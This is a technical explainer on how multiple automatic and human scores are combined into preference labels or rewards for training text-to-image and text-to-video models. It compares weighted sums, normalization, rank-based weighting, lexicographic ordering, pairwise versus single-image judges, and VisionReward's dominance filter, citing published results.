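CLIP has the largest weight but accounts for about a fifth of the margin. The shares are approximate because the same formula was used to select the pairs, which favoured large gaps on the scores that already dominated.

The VQA score also changes in steps. With nine questions, each answer changes the VQA score by about 11 points and the weighted total by 3.9. To offset one answer, the other image would need to lead by about 7 points on CLIP, which is more than the average gap, or by 39 points on aesthetics. One mistaken answer from BLIP-2 can therefore decide which of two similar candidates ranks higher.

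### What normalizing repairs

The usual remedy is to normalize each score before adding, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that all the scores vary equally widely. Recent work on this comes mostly from reinforcement learning, where the image model generates pictures during training and the scores act as rewards, but the arithmetic is the same. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) warns that rewards with a larger magnitude or variance dominate a weighted sum. Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, call such rewards "loud" and normalize each one separately within a group of images made from the same prompt.

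*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes a case much like AGFSync's, in which the rewards are a preference score and a yes/no checklist. Training the model FLUX.1-dev on either reward alone made it worse on the other. Normalizing both rewards and training on them together raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. These gains are relative to single-reward training, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from normalizing.

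A developer has to apply the weights after normalizing the scores. Multiplying a score by 3 beforehand also triples its standard deviation, so normalizing cancels the 3. *RVPO* (2026), a paper on language models, describes this effect for yes/no criteria.

Normalizing keeps differences in units from affecting the total, but someone still has to choose the weights. It can also distort the differences between images. If all eight candidates match the prompt equally well, their alignment scores differ only by noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes that noise as large as a real difference. The effect is extreme with only two images, because normalizing gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1 on each attribute, whatever the gap. In the running example, B's 4-point lead on aesthetics then counts the same as its 1-point lead on detail, and A's flip point moves from 0.56 to 0.50.

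Normalizing also doesn't correct for overlap between scores. CLIP and VQA both measure alignment, so a sum of the three AGFSync scores counts alignment twice. Even after normalizing, a high score on one attribute can make up for failure on another. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalizes each reward separately, then adds a gate that depends on the prompt and a veto meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards.

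### Counting wins across many images: RankDPO

AGFSync keeps only two of its eight images per prompt and records which one scored higher. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues keep every image and its rank in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024, presented at ICCV in October 2025). They took 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and made one image per prompt with each of four models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade).

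Five scorers label the resulting dataset, Syn-Pic: HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, ImageReward and VQAScore. Each scorer compares every image with the other three, and an image's score $\phi$ is the share of its 15 comparisons that it wins. Because only wins count, the scorers' different scales don't matter, but the sizes of the gaps between images are lost. Four of the five scorers measure overall preference, so each has its own built-in weighting of the attributes.

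The training method, RankDPO, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to all six pairs of the four images and multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|2^{\phi_i}-2^{\phi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\tau$ is the image's rank, with 1 for the best. The first factor, the gain, is large when the two images' win shares differ widely. The second gives more importance to the top of the ranking. If four images win 13, 9, 6 and 2 comparisons, the pair of best and worst counts about 16 times as much as the pair in the middle. A close call that could easily be wrong therefore has little effect on the model.

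RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.61 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.70 to 0.74 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Karthik and colleagues also compared several ways of labelling the data and weighting the loss, using SDXL and a benchmark of long prompts. In the table, DSG is the percentage of questions about the prompt that a separate model answers correctly from the image.

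| Training of SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, human labels from Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO, labels from HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| DPO, five scorers, weighted by gain | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

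Using five scorers instead of one raised the DSG score by 0.8 points but slightly lowered visual quality. Weighting by gain accounts for nearly all of the further improvement, so the ranking adds little. VQAScore is also one of the five scorers used for labelling, so it is a less independent measure than DSG.

The human labels did worse than the automatic ones, but they came with older and weaker images. When the team rebuilt Syn-Pic with images from SDXL alone, visual quality reached only 0.74, so the gain in visual quality probably came more from the other three models' images than from the labels. Karthik and colleagues report that scoring Syn-Pic automatically cost under $20, and they estimate that human labels for Pick-a-Pic v2 would cost $47,950 at five cents per comparison.

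### A continuous weight for each image: Diffusion LAIR

Diffusion LAIR, the method in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, keeps the sizes of the gaps as well. It gathers all the Pick-a-Pic v2 images that share a prompt, up to 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10 for SDXL, and scores them with PickScore. An image with score $r_i$ in a group of $N$ receives the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}-\frac{1}{N}$$

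Here $\tau$ is a temperature, unrelated to the rank in RankDPO. A low temperature concentrates the positive weight on the best image. The weights in a group add up to zero, so better images get a positive weight and worse ones a negative weight. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the implicit reward of image $i$, estimated from noise-prediction errors as in Diffusion-DPO. The squared term penalizes large changes. For each image the loss is lowest at $s_i=Nw_i/2\lambda$, so training has a definite target. The DPO loss has no such stopping point and keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows.

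Continuous weights could also be used with a weighted sum. In the running example, with the totals as scores and a temperature of 1, equal attribute weights give B +0.23 and A −0.23. If the weight on alignment rises to 0.60, A leads by only 0.2 points and gets +0.05. At the flip point both continuous weights are zero, whereas under DPO a tiny change in the attribute weights there reverses the label. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* uses only PickScore, however, so this combination is untested. The result would also depend on score scale again, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\tau$.

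On GenEval, Diffusion LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.4 to 51.4, compared with 43.3 for Diffusion-DPO. SDXL rose from 55.1 to 59.2, though its counting score fell from 42.8 to 39.7. To test which information in the scores mattered, the team trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simplified scores and evaluated them with ImageReward, which was not used for labelling. The untuned model scored 0.17 and full LAIR scored 0.81. Training only on which image was best gave 0.78, while replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks gave 0.58. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying the best image, and the exact gaps between scores added a little. The team's own version of RankDPO reached 0.40, but they built it without official code and trained it on PickScore rankings instead of Syn-Pic.

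The method also tolerated noisy scores. The tuned models' images scored about 0.75 points higher on PickScore than the untuned model's. When the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every training score, about 69% of that improvement remained. This noise is independent for each image, so it partly cancels over a large dataset. Averaging over more images does not remove a consistent bias, such as a scorer's preference for attractive images over faithful ones.

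## Putting attributes in a fixed order: Qwen-Image-2.0

With a weighted sum, a large lead on one attribute can make up for a deficit on another. A fixed order of attributes prevents this. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe such an order in their work on Qwen-Image-2.0, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Annotators saw two images made from the same prompt and compared them on four attributes, in this order:

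1. consistency with the text of the prompt
2. structural distortion
3. texture quality
4. aesthetic appeal

This is a lexicographic rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words. An attribute matters only when the images tie on every attribute above it, just as the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

The team used the labels to train a scorer for reinforcement learning, not for DPO. The labelling rule would also work for DPO, because it produces one winner per pair.

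### What counts as a tie

In the cube-and-sphere pair, image A leads on alignment by 8 to 6, so it wins immediately. B's higher scores on detail and aesthetics don't affect the result, although they made B the winner under equal weights.

The order is equivalent to an extreme set of weights. If all scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, a weighted sum with weights of 100, 10 and 1 always picks the same winner as the lexicographic rule. The largest possible lead on the two lower attributes adds 9 × 10 + 9 × 1 = 99 to the sum, while a one-point lead on the top attribute adds 100.

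The rule therefore needs no weights, but someone still has to decide how close two images must be on an attribute to count as tied. The table applies the rule to the example in the order alignment, detail, aesthetics, with the same tie margin for all three.

| Largest gap that counts as a tie | Deciding attribute | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 point | Alignment | A |
| 2 or 3 points | Aesthetics | B |
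| 4 points or more | None | Tie |

Qwen's annotators judged for themselves, without a numerical margin, whether two images were equally faithful. Xu, Gao and colleagues note that images from strong generators usually follow the prompt and have no distortions, so the choice between them depends on texture and aesthetic appeal. Although the rule puts these two attributes last, they may have determined most of the labels.

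*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) gives an idea of how often people see a tie. Fifteen annotators compared images from two methods of rewriting prompts, StruPO and VisualPrompter, judging consistency with the prompt and aesthetics separately. On one set of prompts, StruPO won 31% on consistency, tied 33% and lost 36%. On aesthetics it won 71%, tied 14% and lost 15%. Under a rule that put consistency first, aesthetics would decide the third of prompts that tied on consistency. If the aesthetic results were the same among those prompts as in the whole set, StruPO would win about 54% of the final labels and VisualPrompter 41%, even though VisualPrompter did better on consistency.

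A tie margin can also produce labels that contradict each other. Suppose a one-point gap counts as a tie, and three images have these scores:

| Image | Alignment | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 7 |
| R | 6 | 9 |

Q beats P on aesthetics, R beats Q on aesthetics, and P beats R on alignment. A scorer that gives each image one number cannot reproduce all three results, so at least one label will look like noise even if the annotators followed the rule.

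### What the order does to label noise

A fixed order removes one source of disagreement, because annotators no longer decide for themselves how to weigh the attributes. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) instead instructed annotators to consider alignment, composition, artifacts, sharpness and colour jointly, and not to decide on a single criterion.

The disadvantage of the fixed order is that lower attributes can't correct a mistake on the top one. If an annotator wrongly thinks that one image follows the prompt slightly better, that image wins regardless of texture or beauty. Using several annotators reduces this risk. *TIT-Score* (2025), which also had people check an image's main elements before its small details, collected 15 votes per pair with ties allowed. Ten matching votes settled a pair. Otherwise, an image could still win if at least eight people had chosen a side and 75% of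 them had chosen that image, so six votes to two, with seven ties, would be enough.

The final label also doesn't record which attribute decided it. Qwen's annotators separately marked pairs with distorted text or human figures, so the team could identify some pairs where distortion might have mattered.

### Training a scorer on pairs or on ratings

Xu, Gao and colleagues compared this pair data with ratings of single images. Annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 on quality (clarity, lighting, colour, style and texture) and on fidelity (correct structure and no artifacts). The images in both datasets came from the same pool of generators.

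The team then fine-tuned two copies of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They trained one copy on pairs with the Bradley–Terry model and the other to predict the human rating $y$ by minimising $(R(x,c)-y)^2$, where $R(x,c)$ is the score it gives image $x$ for prompt $c$.

The rating model gets finer scores than whole numbers by averaging the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score $R$ is 4.4.

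The team used each scorer as the reward for reinforcement learning and judged that the one trained on ratings led to better texture and fewer artifacts. They attribute this to ratings measuring how good each image is, whereas pair labels only show which is better. A pair of excellent images can therefore get the same label as a pair of poor ones.

The report's only evidence for this is sample images for three prompts, with no win rates or other measurements. The two sets of annotators also answered different questions, since only those who compared pairs had to put consistency with the prompt first. Some of the pair-trained scorer's weakness on texture could therefore come from the lexicographic rule rather than the use of pairs.

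The final system uses scorers trained on ratings and combines their scores in a normalized weighted sum. The alignment scorer still uses a fixed order. It checks the presence and number of objects first and caps the score of any image that fails. Reinforcement learning raised the model's rating from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena where people vote between images from anonymous models. This gain reflects the whole system, so it is weak evidence about the labelling rule.

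### Asking a judge about one image or two

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *GenArena*. They tested vision-language models as judges, mostly without extra training. In one condition, the judge scored each image alone, and the image with the higher score won. In the other, the judge saw both images and had to choose one. It chose twice, with the images in swapped positions, and conflicting answers counted as a tie.

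The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three judges agreed with people's choices. Of the three, only UnifiedReward had already been fine-tuned to evaluate images.

| Judge | Method | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing | EditScore-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | One image | 49.1 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Two images | 60.5 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | One image | 50.7 | 66.4 | 53.4 |
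| InternVL 3.5 8B | Two images | 61.9 | 83.1 | 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward 8B | One image | 64.2 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward 8B | Two images | 67.0 | 82.5 | 73.3 |

Comparisons were also more stable. Over five repeated runs on GenAI-Bench, Qwen3-VL's agreement with itself rose from 0.73 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Much of the problem with single scores is that they are coarse. On EditScore-Bench, Qwen3-VL gave both images the same score in 23.5% of pairs, and each tie counted as a failure. Breaking the ties at random would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to about 70%, nearly half of the way to 83.7%.

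An automatic judge that sees both images can still be unreliable if it is allowed to declare a tie. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, Qwen3-VL declared one in nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner. Its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose. If a judge applying a lexicographic rule declares too many ties on alignment, too many pairs will be decided by texture and beauty.

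*GenArena* also reports a correlation of 0.86 with a public leaderboard for comparisons and 0.36 for single scores. This difference is weaker evidence because it covers only seven models and the single scores came from a different judge, GPT-4.1.

### Why both findings can hold

The word "pairwise" refers to training data in the Qwen experiment and to the way a judge is questioned in *GenArena*. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) separates models that can score an image alone from models that need a second image for comparison. Models that can score an image alone can still learn from pairs, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that many image scorers do. Both of Qwen's scorers rate one image at a time, so the Qwen experiment compares two kinds of training data. *GenArena* compares two ways of questioning a judge without changing its training.

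An untrained judge has no fixed standard for separating a 6 from a 7, and training on ratings can provide one. The table supports this explanation. Showing two images instead of one adds 11 points for the untrained judges on image generation but only 3 for UnifiedReward, whose score drops slightly on EditScore-Bench.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training directly in *Think Before You Score*. They fine-tuned a judge on about 48,000 generated and edited images with written assessments and scores. This raised its agreement with people on GenAI-Bench from 58.9% to 70.1% when it rated images one at a time. Further training on about 4,000 pairs raised agreement to 71.2%, so training on pairs can improve a judge that has already learned a scoring scale.

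The same work suggests another reason a scorer trained only on pairs might make a poor reward. Like the DPO loss, a Bradley–Terry objective keeps favouring a wider gap between the preferred and rejected images. In the team's trials, this pushed scores towards the two ends of the scale, where they no longer reflected image quality. Bai and colleagues avoided this with a reward that stops growing once the gap passes a set margin.

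Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested whether single-image scores are better for reinforcement learning and comparisons better for evaluation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an untrained Qwen3-VL 8B as the judge, changing only how they asked it to judge the images. They then measured how often the scorer HPSv2.1 rated the tuned model's image higher than the original model's.

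| How the judge compares eight images | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Rates each image alone | 56.2 |
| Sees all eight at once | 55.0 |
| Sees two at a time, in one order | 62.6 |
| Sees two at a time, in both orders | 66.4 |

So comparisons can also work better in reinforcement learning if the judge hasn't been trained to rate. This judge chose the first image shown in 62.5% of single-order comparisons, so the order of the images matters. The best method adds up the judge's confidence over both orders instead of counting two votes, so it can still pick a winner when the answers conflict.

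Comparing every pair of eight images in both orders takes 56 questions, while rating each image separately takes eight. Chang and colleagues also found groups of images in which the judge chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so a judge that compares pairs well does not always produce a consistent ranking.

### Combining an overall preference with a checklist

Under a strict order, beauty counts only after faithfulness is settled, while under an overall preference score, beauty can make up for missing objects. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines elements of both approaches and, like Qwen's system, uses reinforcement learning.

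The preference score comes from a model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website, where people choose between images from competing models. A checklist with an average of 18 yes/no questions per prompt measures faithfulness. The questions form a tree, so if an image lacks a cube that the prompt asked for, for example, the question about the cube's colour automatically counts as failed.

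A second checklist penalizes things the prompt did not request. It applies only to prompts that a language model classified as strict, about 31% of the total. Someone who writes a less strict prompt, such as "cat in red moccasins", may welcome an added background. The three scores have equal weights after normalization.

Finally, detectors look for garbled text and for photographic realism where the prompt asks for another style. If a detector finds a fault, the veto removes any positive preference reward:

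$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the normalized preference score, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An image without faults gets no bonus. The veto resembles a lexicographic rule in that no amount of appeal can make up for the lost reward, but a faulty image can still earn points for faithfulness.

The team tuned the model FLUX.2-dev with different combinations of these rewards. Two language models then compared the tuned versions' images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts.

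| Rewards used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Win rate, GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with the second checklist for strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, with the veto | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Training on either reward alone produced a model that was no better than the original or clearly worse. With the preference reward alone, faithfulness fell below the original model's and kept falling during training. Combining the two rewards helped, according to both judges.

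The value of the second checklist is less certain, since it added 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge but only 0.4 with GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single training run. Restricting this checklist to strict prompts seems to matter, because applying it to every prompt gave 60.5% with Gemini.

The veto did not clearly improve the win rate. But when the team instead added the detectors' results as another score, so that images earned points for passing, the win rate with Gemini fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. In live voting on Arena, the original FLUX.2-dev scored 1133, the version with both checklists 1190, and the averaged model 1202.

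## Keeping only pairs won on every attribute: VisionReward

A weighted sum and a fixed order both usually pick a winner in a conflicting pair, so the model trains on a label that is wrong for at least one attribute. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drops such pairs instead. It scores images using yes/no questions and keeps only pairs in which one image is at least as good as the other on every attribute.

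### The checklist

The team took 16,000 images from each of three public collections: Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and the data behind ImageReward. Annotators judged these 48,000 images one at a time on five attributes, which the team divided into 18 sub-attributes. For each sub-attribute, they chose from a graded list. The options for clarity were "very clear", "clear", "ordinary", "blurry" and "completely blurry".

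The team then converted each choice into yes/no answers. An image with "ordinary" clarity gets a "no" for being very clear and for being clear, and a "yes" for not being blurry and for not being completely blurry. The last column of the table shows the sum of the weights the team later learned for each attribute's questions.

| Attribute | Sub-attributes | Questions | Example | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
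| Alignment | 1 | 1 | Does the image show the prompt? | 2.35 |
| Composition | 5 | 13 | Is the main subject prominent? | 1.27 |
| Quality (clarity, colour, lighting) | 5 | 14 | Are the colours bright? | 0.41 |
| Fidelity (realistic detail, correct bodies) | 5 | 25 | Does the face avoid serious errors? | 0.49 |
| Safety and emotion | 2 | 8 | Is the image harmless? | 0.08 |

The 61 yes/no questions give about 3 million answers, derived from fewer than 900,000 annotators' choices. Annotators agreed on 89.29% of the answers. They probably chose the same option less often, because two people who pick neighbouring options for clarity still agree on three of the four answers. At this agreement rate, about 6.5 of the 61 answers differ per image, so two annotators could have chosen different options on as many as six of the 18 sub-attributes.

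The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model, CogVLM2, to answer the questions. Most images are ordinary in most respects, so the team discarded surplus answers until each question had roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, leaving only 97,680 answers for training. The tuned model answered 79% to 84% of test questions correctly, depending on the attribute, while GPT-4o answered 62% to 73% correctly. It was right only 26% of the time on whether the hands in an image were "essentially correct", far below the 50% expected from guessing. For alignment, the team instead used VQAScore, an existing scorer that estimates how likely it is that the image shows what the prompt describes.

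### Learning the weights from people's choices

An image's reward is a weighted sum of its "yes" answers:

$$R(x)=\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and $w_i$ is the question's weight. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this form in the version published at the AAAI conference. The 2024 version counted a "no" as −1, which doubles every gap between image scores but leaves the images' order unchanged.

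AGFSync's developers chose three weights by grid search. VisionReward has far more weights, and the team learned them from 44,000 pairs in which people had made an overall choice (24,000 from HPDv2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's data). They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability that people prefer the first image as

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\big[a_i(x^1)-a_i(x^2)\big]\Big)$$

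This is the Bradley–Terry model with the checklist total as the reward. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

A small example with three of the published weights shows how this works:

| Question | Weight | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the image not empty? | 0.583 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | Yes | No |
| Does the image avoid being fragmented? | 0.115 | No | Yes |

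Image 1 scores 0.583 + 0.211 = 0.794 and image 2 scores 0.583 + 0.115 = 0.698. The gap is 0.096, so the predicted probability that people prefer image 1 is $\sigma(0.096)=0.524$. Suppose people actually chose image 2. The prediction was then too high by 0.524. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the weight for "not monotonous" by 0.052, to 0.159, and raises the weight for "avoid being fragmented" by the same amount, to 0.167. Image 2 now scores 0.750 and image 1 scores 0.742. The weight for "not empty" stays the same because both images had the same answer to that question.

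After each pass through the data, the procedure also sets any negative weight to zero. Negative weights appear because the answers overlap. For example, an image that is "very clear" is also "clear", so the regression can give one question too much weight and compensate with a negative weight on the other. In the final list, 27 questions have a weight of zero and 28 have a positive weight. The remaining questions only check whether the image contains something to judge, such as hands or a background.

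Alignment has slightly more weight than all the other questions combined (2.35 against 2.24). As with AGFSync, a weight alone does not show how much a score matters. "Not empty" has the second-largest weight, but it rarely separates two candidates because few images are empty.

The regression predicted 80.3% of people's choices on the HPDv2 test set when fitted on only 500 pairs. With 4,000 pairs it reached 81.3%, and more data made no difference. Using just the eight questions with the largest weights gave 80.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full list. The older scorers HPSv2 and MPS do slightly better on this test, but they do not show which attributes produced a score.

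### An audit of Pick-a-Pic

Xu, Huang and colleagues used the finished scorer to examine 10,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic. For each sub-attribute, they compared the share of "yes" answers for the winning images with the share for the losing ones. The labels were biased towards some sub-attributes over others. They then tuned SDXL on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO, generated images for the same 10,000 prompts and compared them with the original model's images. The tuned model had a similar bias. Its images were more attractive but somewhat less safe, and they had more problems with human bodies.

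The team's explanation is that when two attributes conflict, people may consistently favor one of them. Training then improves that attribute and worsens the other. Users may want some of this, since people can reasonably care more about beauty than about a small anatomical error. But Diffusion-DPO moves the model towards everything in a winning image, including a distorted hand that the person only tolerated.

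The audit's results on bodies are less certain than the rest because the measurements came from VisionReward. Its answers to "Does the human body in the image avoid errors?" were correct only 59% of the time, compared with 91% when the question was about serious errors.

### The selection rule

The team's remedy, called MPO (multi-objective preference optimization), changes which pairs enter the training data and leaves the Diffusion-DPO loss as it is. For each prompt, the image model makes several candidates. VisionReward scores each one separately on every attribute, by adding up the weights of the "yes" answers within that attribute. If $R_k(x)$ is the score on attribute $k$, a pair qualifies when

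$$R_k(x^w)\ge R_k(x^l)\quad\text{for every attribute }k$$

Xu, Huang and colleagues call this dominance. Their definition is looser than the usual one, which also requires the winner to be strictly better on at least one attribute. Under their inequality, two images with identical scores dominate each other, so the pair would qualify in both directions. In their video experiments, a minimum gap in the total score excludes pairs with identical scores.

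MPO drops the cube-and-sphere pair, because A wins on alignment and B on the other two attributes.

Suppose the model also made an image C, which scores 8 on alignment, 9 on aesthetics and 7 on detail. C is at least as good as A and B on every attribute, so the rule keeps two pairs, C over A and C over B. C is more attractive and more detailed than A, and follows the prompt no less closely. It follows the prompt better than B and is no worse on the other attributes. Training on these two pairs never rewards the model for giving up one attribute to gain on another. But the pairs don't show whether people would choose A or B, so if users would accept a misplaced cube in a much prettier picture, the model cannot learn this from MPO's pairs.

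The rule needs no weights between attributes. Doubling every weight in composition, for example, would double both images' composition scores without changing the result of the comparison. Weights within an attribute still matter, because each attribute score is a weighted sum. An image with a badly drawn face can win on fidelity if its other details are good enough. A question with a weight of zero can never cause a pair to be excluded. "Is the image completely safe?" has a weight of zero, so a less safe image can still count as the winner.

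### Testing the rule on video

The direct comparison between MPO and ordinary selection used the text-to-video model CogVideoX-5B. VisionReward's video checklist has 64 questions on nine attributes. Four of these attributes apply only to video: stability, motion, physics, and preservation (whether objects keep their shape). The team learned the weights for video from 1,795 pairs.

Both methods used about 5,000 pairs and 300 training steps. Ordinary DPO used pairs whose total scores differed by at least 0.8. MPO required a difference of only 0.6, but the winner also had to match or beat the loser on every attribute. The table gives VisionReward's scores for the resulting videos.

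| Model | Alignment | Quality | Motion | Physics | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| MPO | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Ordinary DPO improved the overall score but lowered alignment slightly, by 0.036, while MPO improved both. The question of whether a video meets every requirement in the prompt has a weight of 0.954, so alignment would drop by this much if about four more videos in every hundred failed that question and nothing else changed.

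Xu, Huang and colleagues also found that 1,456 of the 5,270 pairs in the ordinary DPO data did not meet the dominance condition. In more than a quarter of the pairs, the winner was worse on at least one attribute, even though the gap in total score was large. When the team used the same minimum gap of 0.6 for both methods, ordinary DPO had 6,473 pairs but scored only 4.442, so its lower score was not due to a shortage of data.

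Motion fell by 36% with ordinary DPO and by 21% with MPO. The drop with MPO is surprising, because none of its winners had a lower motion score than the loser. The learned weights probably explain it. All four questions about how much objects move have a weight of zero, so the motion score depends only on two questions about camera movement. A video with nearly motionless objects can therefore beat one whose objects move more without losing on "motion". Still objects also keep their shape more easily, so training that rewards preservation may favour them.

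Motion also declined when the team used MPO on a smaller model, CogVideoX-2B, whose score fell from 0.047 to 0.036. The filter ensures that no selected pair directly favours the worse video on an attribute, but the trained model can still get worse on that attribute, particularly if most pairs are tied on it.

VisionReward chose the training pairs and also scored the results, so a model that learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would look better than it is. Ordinary DPO had the same advantage, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than either method's gain over the original model. But the gap is small (0.058 overall), and Xu, Huang and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

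Other tests of the trained video models did not rely on VisionReward. On the benchmark VBench, MPO raised CogVideoX-2B's score from 68.43 to 71.54 for showing multiple objects and from 55.60 to 57.57 for showing the right scene. Human judges also preferred its videos to those of a model trained with another scorer, VideoScore. These comparisons changed both the scorer and the selection rule, so they do not show how much the filter contributed.

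### Results on images

For text-to-image training, Xu, Huang and colleagues used SDXL to make eight images for each of 63,165 prompts. Each set of eight images forms 28 pairs, for a total of about 1.76 million pairs. The dominance filter kept 760,000 of them. For comparison, they also trained SDXL with the same settings on 770,000 pairs labelled by HPSv2 and on 780,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. They tested all the models on the prompts in DrawBench, a public benchmark.

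| Source of training labels | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 22.25 | 0.282 | 5.463 | 0.273 |
| People (Pick-a-Pic v2) | 22.45 | 0.286 | 5.511 | 0.279 |
| HPSv2 | 22.58 | 0.292 | 5.599 | 0.277 |
| VisionReward with MPO | 22.61 | 0.289 | 5.612 | 0.279 |

MPO did best or tied for best on every measure except HPSv2, where the model trained on HPSv2's own human labels had an obvious advantage. MPO's lead over that model on PickScore and aesthetics was very small. The differences were larger on VisionReward's attribute scores. Composition rose from 0.755 to 0.894 with MPO but only to 0.765 with the human labels. Fidelity rose from 0.009 to 0.017 with MPO and did not change with the human labels. Safety improved slightly with MPO, from −0.008 to −0.001, and fell to −0.009 with the human labels.

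In the human evaluation, annotators compared two images at a time, considering composition, quality, realism, safety and alignment, and could declare a tie. They preferred the MPO model's images to those from the original SDXL and from both of the other trained versions. This result is better evidence than VisionReward's own scores that the whole system works.

It is weaker evidence about the filter, because the team did not train SDXL on pairs chosen by VisionReward's total score alone. The gain could therefore come from the scorer, the filter or both. The human-labelled pairs also contained images from other, mostly older models, while MPO trained SDXL on images that SDXL had generated. The results for RankDPO suggest that the source of the images can matter more than the labels.

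### How many pairs survive

Every added attribute gives a pair another chance to fail. Suppose there are $k$ attributes, no ties, and the result on each attribute is an independent coin toss. One particular image wins all of them with probability $(1/2)^k$. Either image could be the winner, so the share of pairs that survive is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k=2^{1-k}$$

Ties help, because the rule lets a tied pair through. If each attribute is tied with probability $t$, one particular image wins or ties on an attribute with probability $(1+t)/2$. The surviving share becomes

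$$2\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^k-t^k$$

where the last term avoids counting pairs tied on everything twice.

| Independent attributes | Pairs kept, no ties | Pairs kept, half of results tied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 72% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 44% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| 18 | 0.0008% | 1.1% |

The image experiment kept 43% of its pairs with five attributes, far more than the 6.3% expected if the attributes were independent and there were no ties. Images probably tie often on some attributes. For example, only three questions on safety and emotion have a positive weight, so two harmless images will usually get similar answers and often the same score. The attributes are also correlated, so adding one removes fewer pairs than it would if they were independent. A blurry image, for instance, is likely to lose on both quality and fidelity.

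A developer can compensate for the discarded pairs by generating more candidates per prompt. With five independent attributes and no ties, the 28 pairs from eight images would yield an average of 1.75 usable pairs per prompt. In the experiment, the average was 12, and only 96 prompts produced none. Videos take more computation to generate. For CogVideoX-2B, the team generated four videos for each of roughly 22,000 prompts and kept about 9,400 pairs, or 7% of those possible, though some pairs may have been dropped because they fell short of a minimum gap in total score. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (CaPO, 2025) also compares many candidates by dominance, but takes its pairs from the best and worst groups, called the upper and lower Pareto frontiers.

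The remaining pairs come disproportionately from cases where one image is clearly better. Prompts for which producing an accurate image means making it less beautiful will contribute fewer pairs, though guidance may be most useful on those prompts.

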